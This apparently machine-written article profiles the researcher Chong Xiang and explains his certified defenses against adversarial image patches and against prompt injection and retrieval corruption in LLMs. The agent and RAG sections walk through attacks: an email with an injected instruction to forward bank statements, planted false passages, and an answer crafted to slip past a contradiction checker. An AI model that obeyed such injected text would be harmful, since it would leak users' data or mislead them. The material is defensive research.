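# Chong Xiang: doctoral work at Princeton and AI security research at NVIDIA

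## Education, collaborators and the move to NVIDIA

Chong Xiang is a computer security researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA who works on protecting AI systems from hostile input. He received his doctorate from Princeton University in 2024. Most of his research there dealt with adversarial patches, small regions of an image where an attacker can set every pixel to make a vision model err. Xiang's defenses came with proofs that, for a given image, no patch of a stated size could make the model's answer wrong. From about 2024 he also worked on large language models (LLMs) and the attacks that become possible when these models read web pages and email from strangers.

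### Shanghai and Illinois

Xiang received a bachelor's degree in engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2019. From 2016 he was a member of a network security and privacy lab there, advised by Haojin Zhu. In 2018 he was a research intern with Bo Li at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and an early paper with Li dates from that year.

In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) developed attacks meant to fool models that recognize three-dimensional objects. A point cloud is a set of (x, y, z) coordinates sampled from an object's surface. Depth cameras and lidar, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars, produce point clouds as their raw output. The attacks targeted PointNet, a widely used neural network that Charles Qi and others had designed to process point clouds directly.

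Researchers already knew how to fool image classifiers by nudging pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Point clouds have no grid of pixels to nudge, but they give the attacker a different freedom, since a new point can go anywhere in space. The three authors tried both shifting existing points and adding new ones. In each case they searched for an altered cloud x′ that minimizes

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

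where D measures how far x′ departs from the original cloud x. The term f is the margin by which PointNet's best score for any other class beats its score for the class the attacker wants, and it falls to zero once the attacker's class wins. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to staying inconspicuous. Since the space of possible additions is enormous, the authors started new points at "critical points", the few that survive PointNet's pooling step and so determine its output, and let the optimization move them from there.

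On ModelNet40, a standard collection of 3D shapes, shifting points worked every time within an acceptable limit on movement, and so did adding scattered points. Adding compact shapes, such as balls or miniature airplanes, worked 99.3% of the time with three shapes, 98.2% with two and 78.8% with one. The abstract's figure of more than 99% for all attacks is therefore a little high. How to add such points in the real world was still an open question, according to a footnote, while a printed sticker doesn't pose this difficulty.

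### Princeton

At Princeton, Xiang's adviser was Prateek Mittal, a professor who works on the security of both the internet and AI. Mittal's best-known results concern the web: the Blavatnik Awards, which made Mittal a national finalist in 2025, credit that work with generating over 2.5 billion cryptographic certificates and securing more than 350 million websites. (Those certificates vouch for a website's identity and have nothing to do with the certified defenses below.)

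A search of Princeton's thesis repository did not find a record of Xiang's dissertation, so this account of the doctoral research relies on published papers. Most of them present patch defenses, including PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and PatchCURE. RobustRAG, from near the end of the doctorate, is a defense for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an LLM answers from passages retrieved by a search.

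Mittal co-authored all of these. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) lists its second author, Saeed Mahloujifar, at Princeton, where he was a postdoc with Mittal. By March 2025, Mahloujifar's homepage listed him as a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab.

Tong Wu worked with Xiang on both images and language. Wu started a doctorate under Mittal in August 2021, according to Wu's CV, and was second author on PatchCURE, whose coauthors also included Sihui Dai of Princeton, Jonathan Petit of Qualcomm and Suman Jana of Columbia University. Wu's publication list marks Xiang and Wu as equal contributors to RobustRAG. The two also wrote papers on getting LLMs to follow a ranking of the instructions they receive, and on "Thinking Intervention", a way of steering a model's written reasoning that Xiang and his NVIDIA colleagues later used as the basis for a defense.

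Xiang was in the fifth year of his doctorate by March 2024, when ACTION (2024), an AI security institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, hosted a talk by him. The announcement listed two Princeton honors, the Award for Excellence and the Yan Huo *94 Graduate Fellowship. In 2023, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues' short survey of provable patch defenses for self-driving cars was runner-up for the ETAS Best Short Paper Award at VehicleSec, a vehicle security symposium.

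### NVIDIA

Xiang joined NVIDIA in 2025. According to his NVIDIA biography, he is on the Security and Privacy Research team and focuses on "algorithmic protection for AI models and systems". The head of the group, G. Edward Suh, by contrast, became known for his work on hardware. Suh taught at Cornell University from 2007 to 2023 and worked on secure processors and on circuits that chips use to store secret keys. NVIDIA says Suh's recent research covers secure computing systems for AI and the use of AI to make computer systems more secure.

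Sanjay Kariyappa, a senior research scientist on the same team, wrote a doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech on model theft and data privacy. According to NVIDIA, Kariyappa now works on secure and private agentic systems, in which an LLM takes actions. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) presents IntentGuard, the defense that builds on Thinking Intervention. Xiang's co-authors on the paper include Kariyappa, Suh and Bo Li, the last of them seven years after the internship in Illinois.

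Both NVIDIA colleagues also co-wrote *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agent design. The other authors are Shaona Ghosh, Kai Greshake, Hanshen Xiao and Chaowei Xiao, who also has a post at Johns Hopkins University. Drew Zagieboylo contributed while at NVIDIA and has since left.

Xiang continued to collaborate with Princeton researchers after completing the doctorate. ReliabilityRAG, which Xiang wrote with Wu, Mittal and others, presents a defense for LLMs that answer from web searches. It appears in Princeton University's (2025) list of its papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

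### A sticker on a stop sign

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture based on its pixels. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a two-part post for general readers, Xiang and Mittal (2022) explain patch attacks with a traffic sign. Someone attaches a small printed pattern to a stop sign, and the classifier changes its label from "stop sign" to "speed limit 80". A human driver would see a stop sign with a sticker on it. The attacker finds the pattern, which looks like nonsense, by running an optimization much like the one for point clouds, searching for pixels that push the model toward a wrong label. Once the sticker is up, every photograph of the scene contains the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the car's computer.

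Judging a defense requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. In slides on PatchCURE, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker who can place a 32 × 32 pixel patch with any content anywhere on a 224 × 224 pixel image. The patch covers about 2% of the image and has 37,249 possible placements (193 across by 193 down). Each of its 1,024 pixels has three eight-bit color values, so the number of possible contents is 2 to the power 24,576, which has about 7,400 digits.

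Xiang and Mittal assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense. An attacker who uses this knowledge to design the attack is called an adaptive attacker. Suppose a carmaker adds a filter that detects garish, high-contrast patches and blurs them. The filter may stop every patch the engineers have collected, but an adaptive attacker can add a condition to the optimization so that the new patch must both fool the classifier and get past the filter.

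Early patch defenses did fail in this way. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang and colleagues tested existing defenses, most of which cleaned up the image before classifying it, and found that simple attacks with full knowledge of the defense easily broke most of them. They then proposed the first patch defense that came with a proof.

### What a proof adds

Surviving tests shows only that a defense can beat the attacks somebody thought to try. The number of possible patches has 7,400 digits, so testing cannot come close to covering them all, and the next attacker may be cleverer. ACTION's announcement reports Xiang's view that adaptive attacks keep breaking defenses largely because most defenses offer neither a convincing explanation nor a formal proof of the robustness they aim for.

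Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given input, no attack within the threat model can make the defended system's answer wrong. There are too many possible patches to test each one, so the proof shows that a patch cannot affect the system enough to make its answer wrong, whatever the patch contains.

In a simplified example, a classifier divides a picture into 100 regions, and each region votes for a label based only on its own pixels. A patch of the permitted size can touch at most nine regions, wherever it is placed. On a clean picture of a stop sign, "stop sign" gets 70 votes and "speed limit 80" gets 30. An attacker can switch at most nine votes, so "stop sign" still wins by at least 61 to 39. This proves that no patch of that size can change the answer, without anyone having to test individual patches. If the clean vote had been 54 to 46, switching nine votes would make it 45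 to 55, and the proof would fail for that picture.

Each certificate covers a single image, so researchers report how often they get one. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a correct answer provably survives every attack in the threat model. Clean accuracy is the share that the defended system gets right when there is no attack. Improving one can lower the other, because restricting what an attacker can influence often also restricts the information available to the model. In the toy example, a region that contains only a corner of the sign provides little information for identifying it.

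Certified robust accuracy is also a lower bound, as Xiang and Mittal point out. The proof does not cover the picture with the 54 to 46 vote, but that picture might still be safe in practice if no real sticker can capture all nine votes. Checking a certificate requires knowing the correct label, so the percentage describes a labeled set of test images. It cannot be used to determine whether the sign ahead of a car on the road is among the certified ones.

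The value of a certified defense depends on its threat model. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the appeal of certified defenses, which rule out a whole family of attacks at once, while ordinary defenses leave whoever deploys a model in an expensive cycle of reacting to each new attack. But the guarantee does not apply outside that family. In much of the literature, the family consists of slight changes spread over the whole input, while in Xiang's patch work it consists of arbitrary changes in one small area. A proof that covers one sticker of 32 × 32 pixels, for example, does not cover a larger sticker or two stickers.

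### Agents and indirect prompt injection

An LLM on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a system in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions, such as reading email or running code. The model writes an action as text, the surrounding software performs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text, which it uses to choose the next action. A person may type one sentence at the start and see nothing more until the job is done.

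Xiang and colleagues use the example of asking an agent to summarize the most recent email from Alice and draft a reply, which requires the agent to read the email. An attacker who has broken into Alice's account could send a message that ends with an instruction to search the inbox for bank statements and forward them to an outside address. The LLM receives both the user's request and the body of the email as ordinary language, and it may treat the attacker's instruction as part of its task. If the agent has permission to search and send mail, it could then forward the statements to the attacker.

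This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in data that an LLM reads, so that the LLM follows them. A prompt is the text that someone gives an LLM to work from. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent and only leaves text where the agent is likely to look, which could also be a web page or the output of an outside software tool.

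In the position paper's threat model, Xiang and colleagues trust the user's request and the developer's standing instructions, and assume that an attacker controls part of everything else the agent encounters. This attacker is less tightly constrained than one limited to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The possible damage is also different, because a fooled agent may take actions such as sending an email, whereas a fooled classifier returns a wrong label.

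## Provable defenses against adversarial patches

In an online talk on 28 March 2024, Xiang argued that adaptive attacks keep breaking defenses that lack proofs, with adversarial patches as the case study. According to the abstract on ACTION's website, the talk covered the systems PatchGuard, PatchCleanser and PatchCURE. Xiang also planned to discuss how their algorithms might apply to other kinds of data and attack.

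### PatchGuard

A typical image classifier, such as ResNet-50, computes a grid of local features and averages them to choose a label. The part of the image that can affect a feature is called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel input image, so even a small sticker can affect most features.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the damage from adversarial patches on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They worked out which label each local feature would give on its own. On clean images, 59.9% of these local labels were wrong. A patch covering 3% of the pixels raised this to 84.4% and made the final answer wrong 99.9% of the time. Averaging the features made the damage worse because the patches tended to produce a few very large feature values that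 outweighed all the others.

PatchGuard tackles both weaknesses. It uses a network with small receptive fields, such as BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters. If a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighboring fields are s pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The main version of BagNet in the paper has 17-pixel receptive fields spaced 8 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch gives w = 6. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, it corrupts at most a 6 × 6 block in a grid of 26 × 26 features.

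The defense must also combine the features so that a limited number of corrupted ones cannot decide the result, which is called secure aggregation. Counting votes, as in the earlier example with 100 regions, is a simple way to do this. PatchGuard also uses the fact that the corrupted features are next to each other. For each label, it adds up the evidence across the grid, counting negative values as zero, and then removes the block with the most evidence for that label. It predicts the label with the most evidence left.

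Suppose the attacker wants "speed limit 80". Let t be the evidence for that label outside the patch's block, which the attacker cannot change, and let e be the evidence the attacker plants inside it. PatchGuard deletes the block with the most evidence, so the amount deleted, e′, is at least e. What remains is

t + e − e′ ≤ t

and the attacker gains nothing by making e larger. The attacker can still erase the evidence for "stop sign" inside the patch's block, and PatchGuard will then delete a second block of genuine "stop sign" evidence. To certify an image, the procedure goes through every position of the patch's block and checks that "stop sign" still beats every other label after both losses.

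PatchGuard reached 26.0% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 14.0% for an earlier defense based on voting. Its clean accuracy was 54.6%, versus 76.1% for an undefended ResNet-50. Nearly all of that loss came from the small receptive fields, since an undefended BagNet, which has them too, reached only 56.5%. Deleting evidence lowered clean accuracy much less. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard had 95.0% clean and 86.7% certified robust accuracy. Switching off the deletion there raised clean accuracy by half a point but left no image certified.

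### PatchCleanser

PatchCleanser operates on the input image instead of relying on small receptive fields, so it can work with any classifier. An opaque mask that covers the whole patch removes the attacker's pixels. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can try masks in many positions. It is hard to decide which of the resulting predictions to trust, because an adaptive attacker can influence the prediction under every mask that leaves some of the patch showing.

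The masks must leave no gaps. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per axis, Xiang and colleagues set the spacing s and the mask width m as follows:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

With a 32-pixel patch, a 224-pixel image and six mask positions per axis, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The mask at 0 covers any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32, the mask at 33 covers any between 33 and 65, and so on up to pixel 192, the last place where the patch fits. Using these positions on both axes gives 36 square masks, and at least one of them hides the entire patch.

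In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all 36 labels are the same, it returns that label. Otherwise, it starts a second round, testing the masks that gave a minority label one at a time. It keeps the mask being tested in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and classifies the results. If all 36 new labels match that mask's first-round label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no mask passes the test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

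### Why two rounds are enough

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Certifying an image takes 666 checks, 630 with two different masks and 36 with a single mask. The single-mask checks are needed because the proof includes pairs in which both masks are the same.

Let M be a mask that covers the whole patch. Applying M to the attacked picture and to the clean picture gives identical images, and they remain identical if the same second mask is added to both. The classifier's answer is therefore correct whenever M is one of the masks.

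*If the first-round answers agree*, the shared answer is correct, because M is one of the 36 masks and the answer under M is correct.

*If they disagree*, PatchCleanser could return a wrong label only as a dissenting label that passes the second round or as the majority label. A wrong dissenting label cannot pass, because one of the 36 masks that PatchCleanser adds on top is M, which hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the answers are not unanimous. If the majority label is wrong, M is a dissenting mask with the correct label. Adding any other mask on top of M still gives the correct label, so M passes and PatchCleanser returns its label before falling back on the majority.

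The proof assumes only that a mask covers the patch and that the classifier still labels the image correctly when two masks are applied. It therefore holds regardless of what the patch looks like or how the classifier works.

### Scores and limits

In the first version of the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues reported 83.8% clean accuracy and 60.4% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. In the final version, the figures are 83.9% and 62.1%. They used a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into small squares and compares them with one another. The same ViT scored 84.8% without a defense, so PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Its certified robust accuracy was more than double PatchGuard's.

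About 22% of the test images were classified correctly when clean but were not certified. Certified robust accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, with masks resized to match. The guarantee also depends on the defender's estimate of the patch. If the real patch is larger than estimated, there may be no mask that covers it, and the proof no longer holds. Overestimating the size is safer. Even when the assumed patch had four times the area of the real one, certified robust accuracy stayed well above that of earlier defenses.

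To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser uses pairs of masks instead of single masks, and certifying an image requires checking every combination of four masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified robust accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. Certified robust accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image instead of only a square.

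Masks can also hide the part of an image that the classifier needs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on photographs of German traffic signs. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images. A mask over the center of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and with one classifier PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit images. Training on pictures covered by pairs of the defense's own masks raised the totals to 53.5% and 60.0%. The low initial figures are a little unfair to PatchCleanser, since Xiang's team also trained on pictures with random masks by default. Still, traffic signs are the standard example of why patch attacks matter, and the best classifier in the study left 40% of the images uncertified.

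PatchCleanser is also slow. With 36 masks it took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified robust accuracy was only 44.3%.

### PatchCURE

PatchCleanser reruns the entire network for every masked copy of an image, while PatchGuard runs it once and masks the resulting features. In a 2023 survey of provable patch defenses, Xiang, Sitawarin and others described a three-way trade-off between certified robustness, clean accuracy and computation. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) later identified receptive field size as a key factor in that trade-off in *PATCHCURE*, and built a defense that uses both small and large fields.

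PatchCURE splits a network into two parts. The first has small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited area of the features that part outputs. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to those features. The first part runs only once, while the second, which has large receptive fields, runs again for each mask. PatchGuard's formula gives the size of the corrupted area, so PatchCleanser's proof applies to features as it does to pixels.

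An ordinary ViT compares every square of the image with every other, so a patch can affect all the features. In the first part of PatchCURE, each square is compared only with others in its group, such as a strip two squares wide. The developer chooses how many of the ViT's 12 main layers go into this part. If all of them do, only a final step that takes very little compute has to run repeatedly. If none do, the result is essentially PatchCleanser.

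The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the pixels. PatchCleanser's scores are slightly lower than in its own paper because the ViT here had no additional training data.

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, all 12 layers in first part | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
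| PatchCURE, 9 layers in first part | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The PatchCURE abstract reports an advantage of 16 to 23 percentage points over earlier defenses at close to undefended speed. The comparison is with PatchGuard, the best of the fast defenses at the time. Three fast versions of PatchCURE beat it by 16.7 to 23.7 points in clean accuracy and by 18.2 to 21.1 points in certified robust accuracy. Better training explains some of the gain. BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields scored 67.3% without a defense in the PatchCURE experiments, compared with 56.5% for BagNet in the PatchGuard paper.

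The fastest version of PatchCURE in the table had clean accuracy more than five points lower than the undefended ViT's and certified robust accuracy about 17 points lower than PatchCleanser's. Its strips run the full height of the image, which makes it more sensitive to large patches. PatchCURE also needs an estimate of the patch's size and shape, as PatchCleanser does.

### Object detection and multiple labels

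Xiang also worked on tasks other than image classification. Object detectors draw boxes around things such as pedestrians, and an adversarial patch can hide an object from the detector. ObjectSeeker, a 2022 defense by Xiang, Alexander Valtchanov, Mahloujifar and Mittal, protects against these patches. It masks out everything on one side of a line, repeats this for many lines, and combines the boxes the detector finds in the remaining parts. Some of these masks remove the patch entirely, and the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape to run the system.

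PatchDEMUX (Dennis Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) defends classifiers that give an image several labels, such as "car", "person" and "dog". It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defense, such as PatchCleanser, to each. If the attacker has only one patch, a further procedure gives a tighter guarantee by using the fact that the patch is in the same location for every label.

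### Later defenses

Other groups have since reported higher scores than PatchCleanser and PatchCURE. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking, with overlapping masks placed so that any possible patch is covered by a fixed number of them, six in the main experiments. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and some label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified robust accuracy, the latter 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

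These two certified scores may not mean the same thing. The theorems in the main text of *CertMask* show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the final vote withstands an adaptive attacker. For example, if the six covering masks give "stop sign", the attacker might make one more mask give "stop sign", exactly six others give "speed limit 80", and all the rest give "yield". "Speed limit 80" would then be the only label to appear exactly six times, so CertMask would return it. Perhaps no real patch can control the answers so precisely, but a certificate has to rule out this attack, as PatchCleanser's second round does.

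The single round doesn't necessarily save time either. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that their method's computation grows linearly with the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows quadratically. But their formula gives 1,176 masks for a 2% patch in the main experiments, whereas PatchCleanser needs 666 checks to certify an image and often only 36 to classify a clean one.

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE certify clean test images, but a picture from a deployed camera may already contain a patch. A natural adaptation is to certify the picture if no pair of masks changes the classifier's original answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this check never certifies a successfully attacked version of a certified clean image, because the mask that covers the patch restores the true label, which differs from the original answer.

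MRCert avoids this by using up to four masks at a time. If one mask produces a label that no two further masks can change, MRCert assumes the picture contains a single patch and returns that label. It certifies the label if a third additional mask doesn't change it either. On ImageNet with a 16-pixel patch, Zhou and colleagues report 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked images, a test that PatchCURE fails completely. Their guarantee still assumes that the picture contains at most one patch, no larger than the expected size.

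## Defenses for language models that read untrusted text

When an LLM answers questions from a web search, an attacker can control a small part of its input while the rest is genuine, much as a sticker on a stop sign changes only part of the image a classifier receives. In 2024, Xiang and Wu applied the reasoning behind the patch defenses to this setting with RobustRAG. Xiang's later work also covers agents.

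### RobustRAG

An ordinary RAG system gives the LLM all the retrieved passages at once, often ten. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when an attacker has written some of them. A malicious passage may state a falsehood, for example that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, or it may give the LLM an instruction, as in indirect prompt injection. When one passage in ten contained an injected instruction, undefended systems gave the attacker's answer 66% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

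The attacker in this threat model can write anything in a limited number of passages and place them anywhere in the ranking. The attacker also knows the defense, the LLM and the user's question, but cannot change the remaining passages. Each planted passage pushes one genuine passage off the bottom of the list. The attacker is usually assumed to control one passage in ten, since getting many pages into a search engine's top results is hard.

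RobustRAG has the LLM answer the question from each passage separately, then combines the answers using secure aggregation, as PatchGuard does with features. A malicious passage can affect only the answer drawn from it, just as a patch can corrupt only a small block of PatchGuard's features.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG can count votes, much as in the earlier example with 100 image regions. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Xiang and colleagues developed two methods for free-text answers.

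*Keyword aggregation* ignores answers of "I don't know", extracts the important words and phrases from each remaining answer, and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare ones and gives the rest to the LLM with the question. The LLM then writes the final answer without seeing the passages again.

*Decoding aggregation* combines the answers while the LLM is writing them. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG calculates these probabilities separately for each passage, adds them up and picks the token with the highest total. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For longer texts, if the top token does not lead by a set margin, RobustRAG instead uses the token that the LLM would write without any passages, which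 the attacker cannot influence.

### An example with ten passages

Suppose a user asks an LLM for the world's highest mountain, and an attacker gets one passage into the top ten search results. Seven of the nine genuine passages lead the LLM to answer "Everest". One about the Karakoram range leads to "K2", one about heights measured from the sea floor leads to "Mauna Kea", and the attacker's passage leads to "Fuji".

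With the default settings for short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. Here the threshold is two. "Everest" appears in seven answers, and the attacker cannot lower that count. "Fuji" appears in only one, so RobustRAG discards it. Repeating "Fuji" a hundred times in the passage would not help the attacker, because each answer counts only once toward a keyword.

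The attacker could do better by supporting "K2", "Mauna Kea" or both, since each needs only one more answer to be kept. That leaves four possible keyword lists: "Everest" alone, "Everest" with either of the others, and all three. To certify the question, Xiang and colleagues run the LLM on all four lists and check that every reply contains "Everest". If so, no passage the attacker writes can make the final answer wrong. The number of lists doubles with each borderline keyword, so the procedure stops if there are more than 15 borderline keywords and counts the question as uncertified.

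A similar calculation works for decoding aggregation. If the nine genuine passages give "Everest" a total probability of 6.8 and "K2" a total of 1.1, a malicious passage can add at most 1 to "K2", which leaves "Everest" far ahead. The certification repeats this check for every token. In longer texts, the attacker can sometimes choose between the leading token and the one the LLM would write without passages. The procedure then follows both branches, and the certified score is the lowest score among the resulting texts.

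### Certified results

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The models answered questions from RealtimeQA, which covers the news, and Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google. They also wrote short biographies, which another LLM graded out of 100. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with certificates against one malicious passage in ten.

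| Task | Undefended, clean | Keyword, clean | Keyword, certified | Decoding, clean | Decoding, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies (score) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where RobustRAG only has to count votes, certified accuracy was 69% with Llama-2-7B and 71% with Mistral-7B. Certification takes a lot of computation, so each test used only 100 questions, or 50 people for the biographies. Some other biography tests had too many possible texts to check, so the researchers graded a random sample of 100. Those scores are estimates and do not prove worst-case accuracy.

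RobustRAG did much better against real attacks than its certificates guarantee. With Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was 38%, but the system answered 72% of the questions correctly under prompt injection. Certified accuracy is lower against stronger attackers. It falls to 28% if the attacker can overwrite any one of the ten passages instead of only pushing out the last, and to zero if five of the ten passages are malicious.

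### The cost of isolation

RobustRAG works best when a single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose someone asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. One passage may name Jørn Utzon as the architect, and another may give his birthplace as Copenhagen. An LLM can answer if it reads both passages together, but may respond "I don't know" if it reads only one. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that do not require combining passages. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each.

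RobustRAG can also put several passages in each group. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, decoding aggregation had lowered clean accuracy by seven points, and using groups of three eliminated that loss. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one malicious passage corrupts a quarter of the answers, and certified accuracy falls. Long answers also get worse when RobustRAG reduces them to keywords, as the biography scores show. Depending on the task and method, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system.

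### ReliabilityRAG

RobustRAG gives the first search result no more weight than the tenth, because Xiang and colleagues considered rankings too easy to manipulate. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argued instead that an attacker should find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom, because search engine companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang was the fourth of the paper's six authors.

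ReliabilityRAG also starts by having the LLM answer from each document separately. A smaller language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The LLM then reads the selected documents together and writes the final answer, which loses less detail than working from a list of keywords.

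If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the selected set contains exactly the genuine documents. The genuine documents all agree, so they form a valid set. A malicious document contradicts each of them, so any valid set that includes it can contain only malicious documents and must be smaller.

A second theorem allows the checker to make mistakes. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the error rates stay below certain limits, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, which may not hold against an adaptive attacker, since one cleverly worded answer might get past every comparison. RobustRAG's certificates, by contrast, do not depend on how well a model judges hostile text.

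Shen and colleagues tried one attack of this kind, in which a malicious document leads the LLM to answer "Everest or Fuji". That answer does not contradict "Everest", so the document is more likely to survive. In a test where the malicious document ranked first, the attack raised its survival rate from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy did not fall, because the LLM often chose the correct answer when it read the documents together. They also describe an attack that their proof does not cover, in which a document is harmless when the LLM reads it alone and takes effect only when other documents are present.

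With ten documents and Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG's keyword method. When the top document contained an injected instruction, the scores were 68% and 53%. The difference was larger when the attacker controlled the four lowest-ranked documents, with scores of about 52% and 26%. However, RobustRAG's own paper reported 71% for the keyword method on the same questions without an attack, also with Mistral-7B. Differences in the search results and the grading probably account for some of the gap between 56% and 71%.

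Checking every possible set of documents is fast for up to about 20 documents but impractical for 50. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples that favor highly ranked documents, gets an answer from each sample and looks for contradictions among the answers. Favoring highly ranked documents makes the top result a weak point. On RealtimeQA with 50 documents, an injected instruction succeeded about 22% of the time in the top-ranked document and 1% in the lowest-ranked. RobustRAG was more resistant to injections in the top-ranked document.

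### Marking authority and steering reasoning

An LLM converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Those numbers normally do not show whether the text came from the developer or from a web page, although special tokens may mark where each part of the input begins. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues add a second list of numbers that labels each token as a system instruction, a user instruction, outside data or the model's own output. Xiang was the eighth of ten authors. On Llama-2-13B, an average of 66.4% of prompt injections failed with the new labels, compared with 50.6% with special separator tokens. They acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

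Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Thinking Intervention, that inserts sentences into those steps, usually at the beginning. If a user asks for text without commas, for example, the inserted sentence may be "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The model continues from there as if it had written the sentence, and the developer does not need to retrain it. Xiang was the second of five authors. In a test with irrelevant instructions hidden in data, one 32-billion-parameter model ignored 50.2% of them with the method, up from 34.8% without it, and its performance on the main task barely changed.

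### IntentGuard

IntentGuard uses Thinking Intervention to detect prompt injection by trying to identify which instructions the model is going to act on. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, on which Xiang was the second of six authors, argues that looking for text that resembles an instruction is the wrong test. For example, a professor's email about homework is full of instructions, but it does no harm if the agent only summarizes them.

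IntentGuard begins the model's reasoning with a statement that the model will repeat every instruction it needs to follow, and the model continues with a list. When the model first produces the marker that ends its reasoning, IntentGuard replaces the marker with a prompt to revise the list. The revision can capture a change in the model's plan, and it prevents an attacker from making the model skip the list by ending its reasoning early. IntentGuard also gives the model an example in which a malicious instruction is missing from the first list but appears in the second. By default, IntentGuard uses the instructions from both lists.

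IntentGuard then finds where each instruction came from. It slides a window across the input, measures how many words each stretch of text shares with the instruction, and takes close matches as the source. The request for a summary matches the user's message, which IntentGuard treats as trusted, while the request to forward bank statements matches the body of the email, which it treats as untrusted.

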